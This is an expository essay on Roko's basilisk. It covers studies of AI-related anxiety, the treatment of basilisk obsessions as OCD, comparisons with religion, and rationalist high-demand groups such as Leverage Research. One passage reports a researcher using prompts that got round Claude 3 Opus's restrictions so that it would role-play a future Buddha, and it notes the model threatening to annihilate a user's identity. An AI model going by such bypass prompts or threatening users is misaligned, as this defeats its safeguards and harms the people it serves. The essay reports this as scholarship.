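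In the review, Jo treats anxiety about AI as a source of stress rather than a distinct psychiatric diagnosis. Jo thinks this stress can bring on or worsen anxiety, depression or OCD in people who are already vulnerable. This fits the pattern in the LessWrong survey, but the evidence is limited. One study Jo cites, of 217 Romanian adults, found that stress from using AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in their anxiety. The study measured both at the same time, so people who were already anxious may simply have found AI more stressful.

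Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023 and reported that 93% had a fear of condemnation connected with AI. They took an existing questionnaire about death, fate, guilt, meaning and similar concerns, and added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. The statements about condemnation were "I often feel anxious because I feel condemned" and its opposite. The result is much less relevant here than it sounds, because neither statement mentions an AI that judges or punishes anyone. Participants who felt guilty about their lives in general could have agreed with the first without thinking about AI.

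Of the 300 participants, 143 (48%) said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. Since 279 counted as fearing condemnation, at least 122 of them said they were unaware of the developments supposedly causing the fear. According to the published table, 82% also denied knowing that life has meaning. These answers suggest that many participants misread the negatively scored statements or that the table has an error.

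The sample also has problems. Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited through social media, using a questionnaire in English, and excluded everyone who had ever had a psychiatric diagnosis so that existing illness would not distort the results. This left out the people whom the LessWrong survey found most likely to worry.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) reports a larger and more careful survey of 1,151 adults in Turkey, conducted between July and October 2024. The survey measured nine attitudes, including general anxiety about AI, "technoparanoia" (fear of surveillance, control or misuse) and fear of a "cybernetic revolt", in which machines act on their own or dominate people. People who used AI were slightly more anxious about it than non-users, and there were no significant differences between age groups. General anxiety about AI was highest among people who scored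 high on technoparanoia or thought that society was overlooking the risks. Those who were confident with technology and keen to learn about AI tended to be less anxious.

Confidence with technology is unlikely to have the same effect on fear of the basilisk, which began among people who knew more about AI than almost anyone. The three statements about revolt come closest to Roko's scenario, but a revolt threatens everybody, whatever they have thought or donated. Uğur and Dursun also left the revolt scale out of their analysis of the sources of general anxiety. None of their nine scales measures fear of being punished personally, so the study can't show how common that fear is or who has it.

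### How a passing thought becomes an obsession

Unwanted and disturbing thoughts are normal. Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues (2014), in *Part 1—You can run but you can't hide*, interviewed 777 students in 13 countries, and 94% reported at least one intrusive thought in the previous three months. Many people have briefly imagined jumping from a high place or shouting in a silent room. Cognitive psychologists think such a thought develops into an obsession because of how the person interprets it and what they then do about it.

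Most readers who feel a moment of fear when they learn about the basilisk take it as a sign that they have read something creepy, and the feeling passes. Most of the survey's worriers were over it within an hour. A reader prone to obsessions may instead take the fear as a warning, reasoning that an idea this frightening must contain some truth. The thought then seems important, and the reader tries to make it go away.

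Trying not to think about something often fails. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (*Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, 1987) asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they did. On average, they thought of it more than once a minute. When they were later told they could think about it, they did so more often than students who had been allowed to from the start. People have to keep checking for a thought to know whether they are avoiding it, and checking brings it back. Later experiments have found that the rebound after suppression is fairly small, but the students had no reason to fear white bears. Someone who believes that the thought itself is dangerous will also be alarmed each time it returns.

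The reader may next avoid anything that might remind them of the idea. In 2014 a LessWrong member guessed that fewer than ten people who knew of the basilisk believed in it, but that more avoided the subject just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction. Avoidance brings immediate relief, which makes the person more likely to avoid the subject again. It also prevents them from finding out that they could have read the page and been all right.

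According to the post on frightening paradoxes, fears of this kind are particularly hard to avoid. A person who is afraid of sharp objects can go into a room that contains none, at least for a while. An "abstract obsession" is about a supposed fact, so the person can't get away from it by going somewhere else. Because complete avoidance is impossible, they are more likely to turn to mental compulsions or to other people.

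Seeking reassurance keeps the fear going in much the same way as avoidance. A friend explains why the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat, and the person relaxes until they wonder whether the friend understood the argument, or whether they described it correctly themselves. Then they ask someone else. As they repeat this, they come to believe that only another answer can relieve their uncertainty, so they never discover that the anxiety would have faded by itself.

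This is different from wanting information. A frightened reader who has never heard a good objection needs one. In the discussion of the same post, one user asked whether the site had any way to deal with mental health problems set off by the forbidden Roko post, and added, "I don't really know who to turn to." LessWrong had no formal help to offer, though a member offered to read anything the user sent. The ban on discussion hid counterarguments that might have reassured an ordinary worrier, and the secrecy gave obsessive worriers more to think about.

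A person looking for reassurance can also ask a chatbot, which will answer the same question as often as they ask it. Jo advises clinicians to find out whether anxious patients use AI this way, and to look for repeated, hard-to-control searches for information about AI. This advice concerns anxious patients in general, but it seems especially relevant to someone who fears a future AI and asks a chatbot about it many times a day.

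### Worrying about an argument one rejects

A person can be caught in this cycle without believing in the basilisk. Many people with OCD who wash their hands for hours know that their hands are clean, but they wash because the doubt feels intolerable and washing relieves it. Similarly, a person can think the basilisk is almost certainly nonsense and still be unable to dismiss the small chance that it's real, particularly when the imagined penalty is so severe. RationalWiki has a section for readers in this position, which notes that people can't always reason their way out of something they reasoned themselves into.

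The survey's donation figures fit this description. People who had worried were about twice as likely to donate to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as those who had not, but their most common gift was $10. If they had secretly been convinced, they should have given as much as they could to protect themselves, because by Roko's reasoning a person who knew about the danger and gave only $10 would be a prime target for punishment. People who said they had worried only because they worried about everything gave less on average than everyone else.

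The analyst suspected that most of these donors had a motive other than appeasing the basilisk. Someone who can worry about a hostile superintelligence probably also worries about the dangers of AI in general, which is reason enough to support an institute that works on them. The survey can't distinguish the two motives. A few false answers could also have distorted the totals, though they would have affected the most common gift less.

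For someone with OCD, a small donation might instead be a compulsion, like touching wood, done to get rid of a feeling and without any serious belief that it would satisfy the AI. Like other compulsions, it would then need repeating. This is only a possibility, because the survey did not include questions about why people gave or how often.

### Refuting the argument

The community has mostly tried to help by offering better arguments, such as the objections on LessWrong's page about the basilisk. RationalWiki's longer list includes the point that decision theories don't bind human beings, so anyone who gets a terrible result from one can decline to follow it. It also compares the simulated victim to a voodoo doll, which can hurt only people who believe in voodoo dolls, and advises readers to spend time with reasonable people and talk about something else.

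Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about when such trades are possible, wrote *Acausal normalcy* (2023) partly to comfort people. He believes that no powerful information hazard about acausal trade survives careful reasoning. He argues that simulating particular strangers in detail is difficult and takes a lot of computation, so agents who cannot communicate would do better to work out which general norms a vast number of agents like them would accept. Those norms probably include respect for other agents' boundaries, as ordinary human decency does. A person who wants to get along with distant superintelligences should therefore behave decently, and does not need to bargain with any one of them. This argument does not depend on finding the flawed step in Roko's.

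This is more useful to a worried reader than another objection to one of Roko's premises, because it replaces the frightening question with a familiar one. But it depends on a guess about what minds unlike ours would agree to, so it can't provide certainty. A scrupulous reader might also ask whether they had been decent enough.

Some evidence suggests that refutations help. According to RationalWiki, other people have worked through the fear and calmed down, and the person who started its article reported that the worried emails stopped after it appeared. That may be because the article reassured people, but readers might also have found help elsewhere or kept returning to the page without writing to anyone.

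### Exposure and response prevention

The standard psychological treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, addresses the fear without trying to prove that the feared event is impossible. The patient and therapist list the situations that set off the obsession and rank them by how frightening they are. The patient then faces them one at a time, usually starting with an easier one, and refrains from the compulsion that would normally follow. With practice the situations become less frightening, and the patient learns that they can tolerate the remaining doubt.

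When the feared event lies in the distant future, the patient can write a short account of it and read it repeatedly. Someone with an obsession about the basilisk might start by reading the name aloud, then read a summary of the argument, and eventually write a page in which the AI exists and punishes them. Afterwards they would not look for a refutation, argue with the page in their head, make a donation or ask a friend for reassurance. If the question came up, they would answer that it might or might not happen, and carry on with what they were doing.

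A LessWrong member once jokingly suggested something similar, called "ontological rejection therapy", in which people worried about basilisks would shout statements intended to provoke every conceivable supernatural or future being. If nothing happened, they would become saner, and if monsters devoured them, their surviving friends would gain valuable data. A therapist would have reservations about the first part, because the absence of punishment today isn't evidence against a punishment due in 50 years. But the patient can learn today that provoking the AI is bearable.

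Good trials support the treatment for OCD in general. In *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Exposure and Ritual Prevention, Clomipramine, and Their Combination*, Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues (2005) studied 122 adults with the disorder. After 12 weeks, 62% of those assigned to the psychological treatment had responded, compared with 42% of those who took the drug clomipramine and 8% of those who took a placebo. Among people who received both treatments, 70% responded. The trial did not study fear of future AI in particular, so applying its results to the basilisk is an inference. The inference is reasonable for people whose fear follows the cycle described above, since the treatment works on that cycle whatever the fear is about. It is less reasonable for people who were briefly frightened or who actually accept the argument.

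Refuting the argument can conflict with treating the obsession. A refutation is informative the first time someone reads it, but with repeated reading it becomes reassurance, and a therapist would ask the patient to stop. For the same reason, a friend who keeps explaining decision theory to someone with an obsession may help prolong it.

RationalWiki recommends therapy for anyone who remains anxious, and suggests that therapists, particularly on university campuses, have probably seen scrupulosity before. They may be less familiar with the ideas behind the basilisk. In a 2021 survey of people in the effective altruism movement who were struggling with their mental health, six respondents said it was hard to find a therapist they could trust or who accepted their values. Some had met professionals who treated the wish to do as much good as possible as a symptom. A therapist who regards all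 concern about AI as irrational could lose a patient's trust in the same way. Exposure therapy requires the therapist and patient to agree on what the patient does when the fear comes, but they can disagree about AI.

Jo's review lists a wider range of treatments for anxiety about AI, including cognitive and behavioural methods, acceptance-based therapy, education about how AI works, and restoring contact with other people. It also recommends checking whether patients can still test their fears against reality. Someone who cannot be talked out of the belief that an AI is already watching or controlling them may have a delusion, which calls for a psychiatric assessment rather than exposure therapy. Serious loss of sleep, withdrawal from other people and thoughts of suicide are all reasons to get help quickly, whether or not the person believes the argument.

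## Is this a religious belief?

Many people who hear about the basilisk think of hell. Critics of LessWrong use the comparison to claim that the argument has the form of a religious one, that it serves its believers as a religion would, and that it is therefore false. They often don't separate these claims. The similarity in form is easy to document, but there is little evidence that the basilisk works as a religion for anyone. Even if both were true, that would not make the argument false.

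### Singler's study

The anthropologist Beth Singler examined the likeness in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in the journal *Implicit Religion*. The journal's name refers to beliefs and practices that people do not regard as religious but that resemble religion in their content or their role in people's lives. Edward Bailey, the Anglican priest who developed the concept, looked for it in places such as an English pub. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci quotes a similar observation by Ian Reader about Japan. People there regularly told Reader that Japanese religion no longer existed, yet they had absorbed religious ideas and activities without recognising them as religious.

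Singler mostly cites written material, including Roko's post, Yudkowsky's replies, the pages about the basilisk on LessWrong and RationalWiki, the Slate article, and two 2015 threads from a Reddit forum about the basilisk, with titles about slaying it or exposing its flaw. She also cites a page about The Game, an internet joke in which anyone who thinks of the game loses. This material can show how people talked about the basilisk, but not how many believed in it. When Singler announced the study in *Don't Read This Post* (2016), she wrote that it would "not debate the logic, or validity" of the argument. She wanted to know how members of forums like LessWrong draw the line between the religious and the secular.

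Singler's title compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, which also relies on enormous stakes. She also points out that people imagine the superintelligence as a being with its own aims that judges what they did before it existed and can reach them after death by simulating them. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, she calls the basilisk an example of the "eternal tormentor model of AI". She thinks futurists rely mostly on a simplified, largely Protestant idea of God as all-knowing and all-powerful, which almost any sufficiently advanced technology could fit.

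Some LessWrong members noticed the resemblance to religion themselves, and a few said they had already heard of the basilisk in Sunday school. The basilisk's strangest feature is that it endangers only people who have heard of it. An old joke applies the same idea to hell. A hunter asks a missionary whether he would have gone to hell if he had never heard of God, and when the missionary says no, the hunter asks why the missionary told him.

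Roko's basilisk, an argument about eternal punishment, came from LessWrong, whose members wanted to perfect human reasoning and, Singler found, treated religion as its opposite. In the 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered had no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without a religion. Most of them could therefore have absorbed religious ideas as children and kept the patterns after losing the beliefs. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, Singler said it was interesting to see an explicitly secular community "adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes".

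But people can also arrive at the same pattern independently. Anyone, whatever their upbringing, who imagines a powerful being that can punish the dead will soon face the questions theologians faced. The survey asked about both family religion and the basilisk, so a researcher could check whether people from religious families worried about it more often, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

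Singler's approach is also hard to test because it seems to fit opposite reactions to the basilisk. Under this approach, members who take the basilisk seriously appear to be repeating a religious pattern, and members who dismiss it as Pascal's wager appear to be defending the border between religion and reason. This matters less for a description of how a community talks than it would for an explanation of why some members believed.

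### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci finds the same inheritance in a wider body of writing about AI. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: people feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promise much the same through technology. In their books, people are held back by bodies that limit what they can learn and eventually die. Both writers predict that machines will soon become far more intelligent than humans, and that people will escape into a virtual world by copying their minds into computers.

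These future minds would resurrect the dead by simulating them. Moravec and Kurzweil think a person's identity lies in a pattern in the brain, so a good enough replica would be as good as the original. Roko's scenario, in which an AI punishes simulated donors, depends on the same premise. Anyone who hopes a machine will resurrect them has therefore already accepted that one could do so to torture them.

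The basilisk differs from these apocalypses in other ways. In the ancient texts, God rescues good people from their suffering and defeats the forces of evil, whereas Roko's AI punishes people who supported it but did not give enough. Moravec and Kurzweil regard superhuman machines as inevitable, while Roko's AI makes its threat because human effort could bring it into existence sooner. Geraci's account therefore explains the origins of some of the argument's ideas better than the argument itself.

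Geraci also argues that hopes of this kind result from the influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. The main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The contrast suggests that religious background affects how people imagine machines, but Japan and the United States also differ in many other ways.

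### Does it do what a religion does?

Comparing texts cannot show that the basilisk serves anyone as a religion. That would require evidence about believers' lives, such as whether they meet, perform rituals, find comfort or purpose in the belief, and let it govern how they treat other people. The limited evidence available suggests that it does not serve as a religion. In the 2016 survey, most worry was brief, and the most common donation from people who had worried was small.

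Hope for the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours, has come closer to religious practice than fear of the basilisk has. A LessWrong post, *The Singularity as religion yes/no links*, concedes that some enthusiasts behave very religiously. It quotes a Facebook group whose organisers planned to message their friends about the Singularity at 20:45 on the first day of every month, because they expected it by 2045. Like a ritual, the plan had a fixed time and a duty to spread the word, but it concerned an event they hoped for rather than a threat.

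Practice can make an unseen being feel real. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann calls this process "kindling", a term Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan discuss in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026). In charismatic churches, for example, Christians at first experience God's voice as their own and come to hear it as separate only after months of practice. Someone who argues with an imagined AI every day might have a similar experience, though no study has looked for this among people who fear the basilisk. Pollak and colleagues think chatbots can speed up kindling because they supply the other side of the conversation, which a worshipper has to imagine.

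The claim also depends on how broadly one defines religion. Geraci and Robinson write that entrepreneurs and scientists who advocate a future of immortal minds in machines "have engaged in religious work". By that standard, nearly any strong commitment to a transformed future is religious, including many political ones, so we learn little by calling the basilisk religious. Looking at particular features is more informative. The basilisk has a judge and a punishment, but it lacks worship, forgiveness and a congregation. Most LessWrong members also rejected it, which counts against calling it the forum's creed.

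### Does the resemblance make it false?

A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be plausible. A description of nuclear war, with fire from the sky and a few survivors among ruined cities, closely resembles an ancient apocalypse, yet nuclear weapons exist. *The Singularity as religion yes/no links* likewise argues that people should ask whether the Singularity hypothesis is plausible, not whether it shares features with religious beliefs. Singler and Geraci don't claim otherwise. Singler sets the argument's validity aside, and Geraci writes that the promises made for AI affect public debate "whether or not they are plausible".

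A resemblance to religion counts against the basilisk if the resemblance is in the reasoning. For example, the objection about rival threats applies to both Pascal's wager and the basilisk, and would apply even if neither involved a god. The objection will not persuade someone who thinks Pascal's reasoning is sound.

The resemblance to religion would also matter if it explained why people believe. If people who grew up fearing hell would find the basilisk convincing whether or not it was true, their conviction would not be evidence that it is true. To show this, a researcher would need to find that acceptance depends on upbringing and not on how well people understand the argument. Even then, the premises would have to be judged on their merits.

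Other writers point to past prophecies that failed. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares the fears of "AI doomers" with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, also says that prophetic books have a poor record, and doubts that machines able to answer emails would lead to godlike ones. AI's progress since then has weakened that doubt.

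The record of failed doomsday predictions is a good reason to distrust people who claim to know from scripture or revelation when the world will end. It is weaker evidence against a danger that someone infers from how machines work. No such record could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. The basilisk also differs from predictions that the world will end, because Roko's AI saves humanity, though it tortures some of its donors.

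### Has anyone worshipped a future AI?

The best-documented attempt is Way of the Future, a church founded by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google. According to Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Levandowski told the American tax authorities that the church would be devoted to the "worship of a Godhead" based on AI. He closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In November 2023 he announced a revival and said that, by his own count, a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

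*Deus in Machina* (2017), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, asks whether the real attraction might be running an AI project with the tax advantages of a church. American law requires a charity that closes to use its remaining assets for charitable purposes, so the final donation does not settle the question.

The church came close to Roko's idea in one respect. On its website, it proposed tracking who had helped prepare for rule by machines, since the machines might want to know who had been friendly to their cause. But the machines would learn this from ordinary records, so this involves no acausal threat.

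Epstein describes believers in the basilisk as a larger and more influential community than Way of the Future, but he doesn't say how many there are or name anyone who serves such an AI. His clearest example of literal faith is Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who looks forward to the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity, which he thinks are the same thing.

Recent accounts of AI-centred groups also describe hope far more than fear. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026), the sociologist Stef Aupers mentions Theta Noir, which trusts AI to save humanity from all evil, and the Spiralists, who try to awaken a divine consciousness in AI. Aupers admits that the evidence is "overly anecdotal". The essay comes closest to Roko's theme in a remark from about 25 years ago, when a software designer in Silicon Valley told Aupers that people would one day deal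 with AIs as their ancestors dealt with spirits, by making bargains with beings greater than themselves.

The psychiatrist Thomas Pollak and colleagues list awakening, recursion, simulation and hidden patterns as the main themes of the Spiralists and similar communities. Their list does not include punishment for failing to help. In *Spiralware*, Pollak adds that people describe their encounters with AI in terms of insight and even grace, and that most of them never see a psychiatrist. The "AI successionists" described in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), who would let AI take humanity's place, are not obeying a threat either, and some explicitly oppose human torment.

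*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines what a chatbot produces on such subjects. In March 2024 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, held two conversations with Claude 3 Opus, one of 43,000 words about consciousness and one of 14,000 words about the end of the world. He used prompts that got round the model's restrictions and asked it to embody Maitreya, the future Buddha. Shanahan and Singler then traced the sources of the model's imagery, which ranged from Hindu and Christian texts to *The Matrix*, without judging whether what it said was true.

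Claude's visions of its own future were mostly benign. In one, it became a "digital bodhisattva" who guided humanity to enlightenment. When Shanahan asked for a goddess, Claude threatened to annihilate the user's identity, but as ecstatic revelation rather than as a penalty for withholding help. One of his opening prompts came from LessWrong, which Shanahan and Singler describe as a source of "implicitly religious thought experiments" such as the basilisk. They expect religious movements centred on AI to keep growing. None of these works describes anyone who worships or serves an AI to escape its punishment.

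### Jokes and sincere belief

Even the participants may not know how serious they are. Shanahan and Singler report an argument on Twitter about Janus, a pseudonymous user who prompts Claude to write strange and prophetic text. A critic complained of "mystery cult horror LARPing" (live-action role-playing). Shanahan suggested that Janus and others were studying the model, testing philosophical ideas, making art and having fun, all at once, and Janus agreed. In *AI nature cult*, Coyne (2026) also leaves open whether one such cult is "belief, provocation or 'serious play'".

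Singler prefers to speak of a spectrum between the metaphorical and the metaphysical, and as an anthropologist she does not have to place anyone on it. But someone who wants to know whether a person will act on the basilisk has to decide where that person falls. Neither tone nor willingness to spread the argument is a reliable sign. Frightened people also make jokes. A believer might keep quiet to protect others or tell everyone to please the AI, and someone who is joking would also tell everyone.

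Sacrifices are better evidence of belief, provided people get nothing else in return. Roko claimed to be following the lottery plan, but a lottery ticket costs very little. Larger sums can mislead too. In 2024 a chatbot called Terminal of Truths, trained on material from conversations like Shanahan's, posted mock prophecies about an obscene internet joke. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency named after the prophecy, and in little more than a week it was worth over $500 million. People could buy the coin without believing the prophecy, as long as they expected someone else to pay more for it.

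Someone who sincerely served the basilisk would make sacrifices that brought them no money, attention or amusement, and would keep making them after their friends stopped finding the subject funny. They would also accept the awkward consequences of the belief, including that hearing the argument is dangerous. Most of the people who called the argument correct in 2016 did not accept this.

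## Do some rationalist groups make extreme beliefs more likely?

People who rearrange their lives around a strange idea usually do so with others, whereas most people who hear of the basilisk read about it alone and soon forget it. According to Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), the rationalist community has contained perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and members of two of them came to think they were dealing with demons. Some of these groups seem to have done no harm, while others left former members traumatised. None appears to have formed around Roko's basilisk, so they are evidence of how extreme beliefs take hold in this community, but only indirect evidence about the basilisk.

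The press often calls such groups cults. "High-demand group" is a more neutral term for a group that asks for great commitment and controls much of its members' lives. These groups differ from ordinary ones in degree. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg guessed that people have five to ten traits in mind, such as unusual beliefs and a charismatic leader, and start to see a group as "cult-y" once it has three or four of them.

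### What members share

Many members came to the community through the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason. Brennan, who belongs to the community, thinks the essays implicitly promise that people who learn to think better can solve all their problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Some readers arrive hoping that somebody will perfect their minds and include them in a plan to save the world. Instead they find ordinary people and techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a therapy workbook. A smaller group whose leader still makes the promise may then appeal to them.

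Many members also think AI will probably kill everyone unless someone makes a heroic effort, yet many lack the skills to work on the problem. Brennan describes people who attach themselves to any project that might help, or who spend hours trying to cure the procrastination or depression that keeps them from being useful. The community admires people who act on unusual conclusions. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of several of these groups, told Brennan that rationalists learn to distrust ordinary experts but don't always use their own judgement instead: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

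Work and friendship overlap too. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions of AI safety, a field that shares many members with the rationalist community. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, which sustains itself because community building and knowledge production reinforce each other. In the podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* (Overthink), Ahmed said that newcomers mostly came from a few technical subjects and philosophy, and read the same handful of books. She described a field with its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, whose members posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work because they felt the matter was urgent. According to *Epistemic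 Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and risked groupthink.

These habits could help a mistake spread. If 20 people accept a claim because they all trust the same essay, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the essay itself. But Ahmed and colleagues describe people working in companies, universities and policy organisations, not the residents of a group house, and they did not set out to measure whether anyone's beliefs had become more extreme. Ahmed also criticises the field and regards much of the recent alarm about AI as hype. Academic disciplines also have shared books, jargon and friendships, and they rarely produce groups whose members believe they are fighting demons.

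### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders led Leverage Research, an organisation that wanted to improve the world by making people more capable. Its staff lived and worked together in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland, and many of them studied one another's minds. The original organisation broke up in 2019.

Brennan traces how some of its researchers came to believe in demons. They began with Connection Theory, which claimed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of people's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers experimented with bodywork and began to suspect that mental processes could spread between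 people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually, they had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to pick up the groceries, and rival factions used occult rituals against each other.

Nobody had to accept all of this at once, and anyone who objected had a lot to lose. In October 2021, Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of her time at Leverage, which Jessica Taylor (2021) quotes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Within a few months of Curzi's arrival, a trusted supervisor told her in private that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. Trainers did deep psychological work, known as debugging, on people they also lived with or made funding decisions about. Junior people debugged those below them but never their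 superiors. According to Brennan, Leverage also provided its researchers with meals and transport and handled their post, and some of them felt helpless after they left.

A researcher who doubted the theory could therefore lose a home, a job and most of their friends by acting on the doubt. Secrecy made this worse because Leverage's research groups hid their work from one another, so the more ordinary groups could not warn the stranger ones that they were going wrong.

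Other former members remember Leverage differently. In December 2021 its former head of operations, who writes as Cathleen, published a long defence of people who attempt hard things. *About Leverage Research*, a LessWrong page, reports a rough consensus that the organisation harmed at least some members. People still disagree about whether it was a cult or a group of adults who were entitled to try something difficult and risk a bad experience. Brennan's interviewees did not blame any single person. The trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be kept awake by panic attacks. The interviewees said that some research groups stayed basically normal to the end, so working at Leverage was not enough to make someone believe in demons.

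### The circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2015 to 2017. She wrote her post to argue that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around the institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

In Taylor's account, the pressure increased in 2017, when the leaders of both organisations came to expect human-level AI sooner. The institute became so secretive that it told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. Others discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when such an AI would arrive, saying that open discussion would bring it closer. One community member told her that if she disagreed with the expected date, she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She adds that Yudkowsky would reject that way of arguing.

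In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed that she was evil, had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers and was in a hell she had created. She asks whether this is surprising, given that people had encouraged her for more than a year to consider that a mere blog post might destroy the world.

Taylor's follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), comes closest to the basilisk of any of these accounts. Taylor writes that her job included thinking about an AI that might torture astronomical numbers of people, which the institute considered unlikely but bad enough to matter. The institute also studied agents that commit themselves in advance and extort one another. It treated the mathematics as an information hazard (true information that can cause harm by being known), in line with Yudkowsky's reaction to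 Roko's post. But Taylor feared causing hell, not being punished as Roko described. She also mentions a long-time LessWrong user who wrote about the basilisk, among other subjects, some months before dying by suicide, though the timing alone can't show that the idea contributed.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander commented on Taylor's first post that she had left out the main cause. He wrote that most and perhaps all of the people in this cluster of psychoses had been involved either with Michael Vassar, a former head of the institute who had since turned against it, or with a splinter group. In Alexander's account, Vassar's circle urged people to free themselves from a corrupt society through gruelling conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. Alexander acknowledged that he did not have hard evidence for all of this. Readers found him persuasive anyway, and Taylor's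 post fell from more than 200 points to 61 while his comment reached 382.

Vassar disputed the account. After speaking to him, Alexander added an update saying they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, in one part of the community, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly started the trouble with some of his ideas, but Vassar still denied this. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor replied that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar and that at least two other former employees had become psychotic without significant contact with him or the splinter group. Two other people who had known Vassar well and had experienced psychosis also said he was not the main cause.

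Taylor and Alexander agree that the people around her contributed to her psychosis, but disagree about which people. Neither can separate those people's influence from the effects of the drugs and the days of lost sleep, both of which can bring on psychosis in people with ordinary beliefs. Others who had worked at the two organisations said their own experience had been very different, and one of them thought that what happened at Leverage was an order of magnitude worse.

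It is also hard to say whether the number of cases was unusual. Taylor counts at least four people who entered psychiatric hospitals, including herself, but some of them belonged only to the surrounding social circle. If one young adult in 500 entered a psychiatric hospital each year (an invented rate), a circle of 200 people would have about one case over three years, and a circle of 1,000 would have six. Four cases would be far more than expected in the smaller circle but fewer than expected in the larger one, and nobody has established how large the circle was.

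### Friendship before belief

Sociologists have often found that people befriend members of such groups before they accept the group's beliefs. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark reported that this was usually the case in an early branch of the Unification Church in California, and they described the final step of conversion as coming to share the opinions of one's friends. Strong ties to people outside the group made conversion less likely. Friendship was not the whole explanation, because converts also tended to have long-standing personal problems and to be looking for a religious answer already. Most people who encounter such a group do not join. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker found that about nine in ten people who attended the same church's residential workshops in Britain never became members.

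Olli Payne took a similar route into Paradigm, Leverage's sister company. Payne moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2018 and went to effective altruism meetups, then to parties, one of them at a Leverage apartment. Payne got to know several employees, attended a workshop in June and worked at Paradigm from August 2019. Payne had moved partly because of communities that cared about the long-term future, so a general sympathy with the ideas came first, then the friendships, then the job. This is one person's story, but it fits the sociologists' account.

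Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that beliefs were the core problem in their groups and that isolation only made it worse. This conflicts with the research less than it seems to, because friendship may explain why people join and beliefs may explain what they do after joining. Former members may also prefer to remember being persuaded by an argument, since that is less embarrassing than having gone along with their friends.

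Brennan gives an example of how a leader can make a doubtful belief look like common sense. Brent Dill, who led the Black Lotus camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. When a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill would ask several other followers what they thought, then send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Even if each follower had only a one-in-four chance of agreeing with him, asking four would give him a 68% chance of finding at least one who did, and the objector would not know what the others thought.

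In the wider rationalist community, friendships should make belief in the basilisk less likely, because most members reject it and a frightened reader who asks around will hear objections. Friendships would strengthen the belief only in a small group that had already accepted the argument and stopped listening to anyone else. Such a group would have an unusually good excuse for its isolation, because the argument implies that telling outsiders about it would put them in danger.

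### A prophecy that failed

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous study of how a group reacts when events contradict its beliefs. Dorothy Martin, a housewife who lived near Chicago, said aliens had told her that flying saucers would rescue her followers before a great flood on 21 December 1954. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. They reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, the committed followers kept their faith and tried much harder to win converts. The book helped establish the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their beliefs or behaviour to escape the discomfort of a contradiction.

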